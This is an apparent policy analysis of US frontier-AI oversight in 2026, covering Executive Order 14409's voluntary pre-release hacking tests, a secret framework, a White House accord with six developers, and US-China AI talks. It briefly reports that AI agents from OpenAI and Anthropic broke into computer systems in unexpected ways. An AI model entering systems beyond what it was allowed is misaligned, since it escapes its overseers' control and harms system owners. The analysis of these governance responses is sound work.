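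The evidence would be stronger if a developer had delayed a model because an outside tester objected, or had paused after a competitor's accident rather than its own. The decision to withhold Mythos comes closer than the later pauses because it came before any harm, but there too the company judged its own product. The METR and Redwood review did lead to repairs, but fixing a flaw in a monitoring system takes little effort and also protects the company.

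### The companies' calls for regulation

By mid-2026 the developers were saying that voluntary restraint had limits. Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that this support depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

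The calls became more specific after the summer's accidents. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to coordinate its pace. Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it.

AI developers had called for binding rules before 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing system in May 2023, but the company opposed California's SB 1047 fifteen months later. A company gives up nothing by asking for a rule that binds everyone until a legislature writes one, so its position on actual bills is more informative. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed in 2025, which counts in its favor, although the law required little that Anthropic was not already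 doing.

The companies also have an interest in blaming the absence of rules for their own choices, but their position is consistent with their behavior. They kept promises that were easy to keep, abandoned the difficult one when they feared losing ground, and stopped when their own systems frightened them. A rule that applied to every American developer would do most to prevent companies from abandoning difficult promises, because it would remove the fear that a careful company will be overtaken.

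## Why the United States returned to frontier testing in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration began asking frontier developers to show their most capable models to security agencies before release, though it did not adopt a safety rule that bound every developer. CAISI had examined such models by agreement all along, but now the White House and the security agencies took up the subject themselves. Trump signed an executive order on frontier models in June and an accord with six companies in September, and his officials opened talks with China on AI risks.

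### The order Trump first refused to sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the general public because of the model's hacking ability. Its Project Glasswing program gave about fifty organizations early access so they could fix their own software. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the administration blocked an expansion of the program on 30 April.

Around the same time, the White House's National Cyber Director met twice with industry about Mythos and similar models. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), his office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots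 toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier approach of innovation without guardrails.

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned Trump that morning. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, says the two men spoke the previous evening.

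Sacks argued that a voluntary review could turn into a mandatory one, slow American companies and help China. Trump gave reporters a similar reason, saying the order could get in the way of the American lead. Politico also reported a more mundane explanation, that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes it as almost identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences. The signed order offers the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, rather than up to 90. It also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult, while the draft had named the director of NIST but not the Secretary.

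Some industry officials had wanted a window of 14 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vice President Vance's counsel, called the cut to 30 days a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

The shorter window also means testers must handle fewer models at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, if the government used the whole window each time, it would have about six models under review at once with a 90-day window and two with a 30-day window. But testers would get only a third as long with each model.

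### How the scheme works

Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defense against hackers. Agencies were to strengthen their own networks, help rural hospitals and local utilities obtain security tools, and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate fixes for software flaws.

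Section 3 deals with frontier models, in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. The director of the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides after consulting other officials.
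3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The order doesn't specify how long the partners should have the model before everyone else, so the total delay to a public release could exceed 30 days. A developer can also skip the whole process. Both the draft and the signed order state that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

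Biden's Executive Order 14110 used a computing threshold, so a developer could work out in advance whether its model would be covered. Under Trump's order, someone must first test the model against a secret benchmark of hacking ability. Hacking ability is a better measure of the danger, since a model trained with modest computing power can still be good at breaking into systems. But the government has to rely on developers to submit their models for testing.

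| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations and models that copy themselves, with wider social harms elsewhere in the order | Hacking ability |
| Duty or request | Duty to report to the Commerce Department | Request, with an explicit statement that it creates no licensing |
| Who tests | Developers, who report their results; US AISI tested some models by separate agreement | Security agencies, with Commerce and NIST in a consulting role |
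| What is public | The computing threshold and the topics of the reports, but not the companies' answers | The outline of the process, but not the benchmark, the threshold or the detailed terms |
| Foreign partners | Officials were to work with allies on common approaches and standards | None named |

Neither order gave the government power to stop a release, and Trump's did not use the Defense Production Act to demand information.

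The Congressional Research Service identifies several weaknesses in the voluntary design. Major developers may decline to take part, the secret criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find dangers. The order also included no new funding, and collecting sensitive details about many frontier models in government systems would give foreign spies an attractive target.

Three days after signing it, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which tells the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. So the NSA, which must judge how dangerous a powerful hacking model is, may also want to use it.

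### The framework that stayed private

The order gave agencies 60 days to agree on the details with developers. On 3 August the White House announced that the agencies had finished on time, but it would not release the document or say when companies would start using it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

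Officials went through the finished version with a larger group of companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part and that the group discussed open-source models. An early-access scheme is harder to apply to such models because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on growing concern about AI threats. No public version is known to have appeared by early December. The government has not published a list of the models that went through the process, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 30-day window has delayed anything.

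Companies had reasons to take part in the scheme even though it was voluntary. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its technology for every lawful purpose. In June the Commerce Department temporarily made the company block foreign users from its two strongest models. Later that month the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models for review as its rivals had done (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon': White House calls on Meta*). By August Meta was among the companies involved in the framework. The public record does not show whether fear of similar treatment persuaded Meta, but the government's restrictions on Anthropic would have given it reason to cooperate.

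### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, but the White House had not done so by early December.

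The first deadlines came out of a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also announce how it will introduce internal controls, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways".
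- By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to meet and review compliance.

The controls are also to cover cybersecurity and biological risks, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), so the accord is broader than the June order. But the companies will coordinate the work through their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. They acknowledged that standards for auditing such controls still need to be developed. Companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to hold back a dangerous model, but published accounts of the accord mention no such promise.

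Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its main task is to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States in the lead. Its remit also includes developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. On 5 November the Justice Department set up a task force to work with Clayton against foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who try to compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

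The Force is also designing ways for the government to receive reports of hacking and other AI incidents, but it is not a regulator. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that neither federal law nor the accord requires developers to report safety incidents to the government. California does require large developers to report serious incidents, so a state emergency office could learn of a dangerous accident before Clayton does.

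### Talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, and their governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

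Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he expects the United States and China to share good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on 11 November by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. As Bessent describes it, this agreement appears to go beyond the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which concerned nuclear weapons. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general and quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain "under human control".

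By early December neither government had announced a separate session of the dialogue, and there was no public sign that either had used the channel. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The lack of a federal reporting duty also weakens the channel, because each government can pass on only what it knows. In China, Delo explains, several agencies share responsibility for AI and some lack technical skill, while many of the best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. That would help officials interpret a warning, but they might still lack the information to send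 one.

### What the dates allow

The best explanation for the June order is the jump in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the cyber director's meetings followed within weeks, and the order deals almost entirely with hacking. Axios reported in early May that the administration seemed to be reconsidering its hard line "in a post-Mythos world". Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the Treasury's surprising role in a cybersecurity program may reflect Bessent's influence over AI policy after Mythos.

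The order does not name Mythos, and some of its content was older policy. The July 2025 Action Plan had already called for the government to evaluate frontier models for cyber risks. Mythos probably made that work urgent and brought in more senior officials.

OpenAI and Anthropic began disclosing their agents' break-ins in July, too late to explain the May testing agreements or the June order. The break-ins also don't explain the timing of the August framework, since the order had already set its deadline. They are a plausible cause of the later steps, because the accord includes a control on models that enter systems unexpectedly, as the agents had done, and the channel with China is specifically for incidents.

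UK AISI worked closely with CAISI on the hacking abilities of frontier models, so its findings may well have reached Washington. But the order does not mention them, and published accounts of its drafting do not mention any British role. American officials also had a more direct source in Anthropic. Tech Policy Press reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had met the company's chief executive a few weeks before the administration's argument over the order. British influence on the order would be the clearest sign that the network helped bring the United States back to frontier testing, but there is no public evidence of such influence.

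Industry lobbying explains the form of the testing scheme better than its existence. Sacks's call delayed the order, and companies won a much shorter window for the government than the draft had offered. Tech Policy Press reports that even after officials rewrote the draft to rule out mandatory licensing, Sacks worried that it would lead there. If industry pressure had been the main force, Trump would more likely have dropped the order.

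California's frontier law had been in force for five months when Trump signed the order, and New York's was due to follow in 2027. A federal scheme could help the administration argue that states need not act. But the order does not mention state law, and a secret test of hacking ability does little to replace laws that require companies to publish safety plans. The September accord resembles the state laws a little more, because it calls for companies to manage risks through internal controls. Reporting on the order and the accord does not identify state laws as a cause of either.

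**Rivalry with China.** Both sides of the May argument cited the rivalry with China. Trump said the draft might endanger the American lead, while a presidential science adviser quoted by Tech Policy Press expected Chinese models to gain advanced hacking abilities within six months and wanted to strengthen American defenses. The rivalry mattered just as much to the administration in 2025, so it cannot explain why the order came in June 2026. It does help explain the secrecy, the stress on protecting intellectual property and the reluctance to slow developers down.

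Domestic politics may also have contributed. In a May letter, Steve Bannon and more than sixty other conservatives urged Trump to require testing of the most powerful models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) also describes considerable support for AI regulation among Trump's followers. Bannon's group wanted mandatory tests and got voluntary ones, so its influence was limited at best, but the letter showed Trump that he could sign the order without losing his whole base.

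There is little evidence that the network helped bring about the American return to testing. The order followed a frightening product from an American company, and the later steps followed accidents at American companies. No known document shows that an allied government pressed for the order or the later steps, or that American officials decided they needed other members' tests.

### Secrecy and independence

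The administration has defended its secrecy only briefly. An unnamed White House official told Axios that even when information is not classified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order and its supporters give better reasons. A detailed test of hacking ability can help attackers, and a developer could train its model to do well on a published test or to score just below the threshold. The NSA knows more about hacking than a small civilian office. Focusing on cyber risk also makes sense because defenders with early access to a hacking model can repair software before attackers can use the model. Early access does not allow a comparable fix for instructions on making a biological weapon.

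A voluntary scheme does not delay developers who stay out, and the government can learn how to run it before anyone writes a law. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported even the original 90-day version. They thought its drawbacks were acceptable because the alternative was government access through private arrangements, with no stable rules.

These arguments are stronger for keeping the benchmark secret than for withholding the framework, which sets terms for confidentiality, staff security and intellectual property. Publishing most of those terms would not help a hacker, and the order does not classify them. The Next Web argues that secret tests, an undisclosed threshold and a government preview together create a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly challenge. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also reports criticism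 of the decision not to publish. An article on the AI Now Institute's website adds that, judging by leaks, the framework omits many of the main concerns about AI safety.

The critics' most specific proposal is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu. She objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while the government keeps the final decision. These centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. But they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at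 resisting the security agencies' interests.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Without them, a bank or power company cannot tell why the government gave a competitor early access to a model that finds software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein support the scheme but share this concern, warning that officials could use the power to favor particular companies.

### Return or substitute?

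The new scheme is mostly a national substitute for the network's testing work. It covers one kind of risk, gives the main decisions to American security agencies, and has no published arrangement for sharing results abroad. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments could become trusted partners, the White House and the European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not reply. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists companies, consumers and religious organizations among the groups that the Super Intelligence Force plans to consult, but not allied governments.

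Cooperation continued at a lower level. The United States was still a member of the testing institutes' network, and CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of a Chinese model seven weeks after Trump signed the order. More cooperation may be happening in secret. The NSA has shared intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for decades and could share test results the same way. That would help three of the network's members but leave out others, including Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, and secret results would put no public pressure on developers.

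The talks with China are also outside the testing institutes' network, but they could give the two countries with most of the world's frontier developers a regular way to compare tests and report accidents. They had none before because China was not a member of the network. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, predicted that American hostility to global governance would give China more influence in international organizations while making those organizations less important, so the hardest problems would need direct talks between the two powers. He saw frontier safety as one area where their interests overlapped.

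Other governments would benefit if the channel stopped an AI accident from becoming a military crisis, but they are not part of the talks and have no right to learn what the two sides tell each other. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In the same speech, he said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation".
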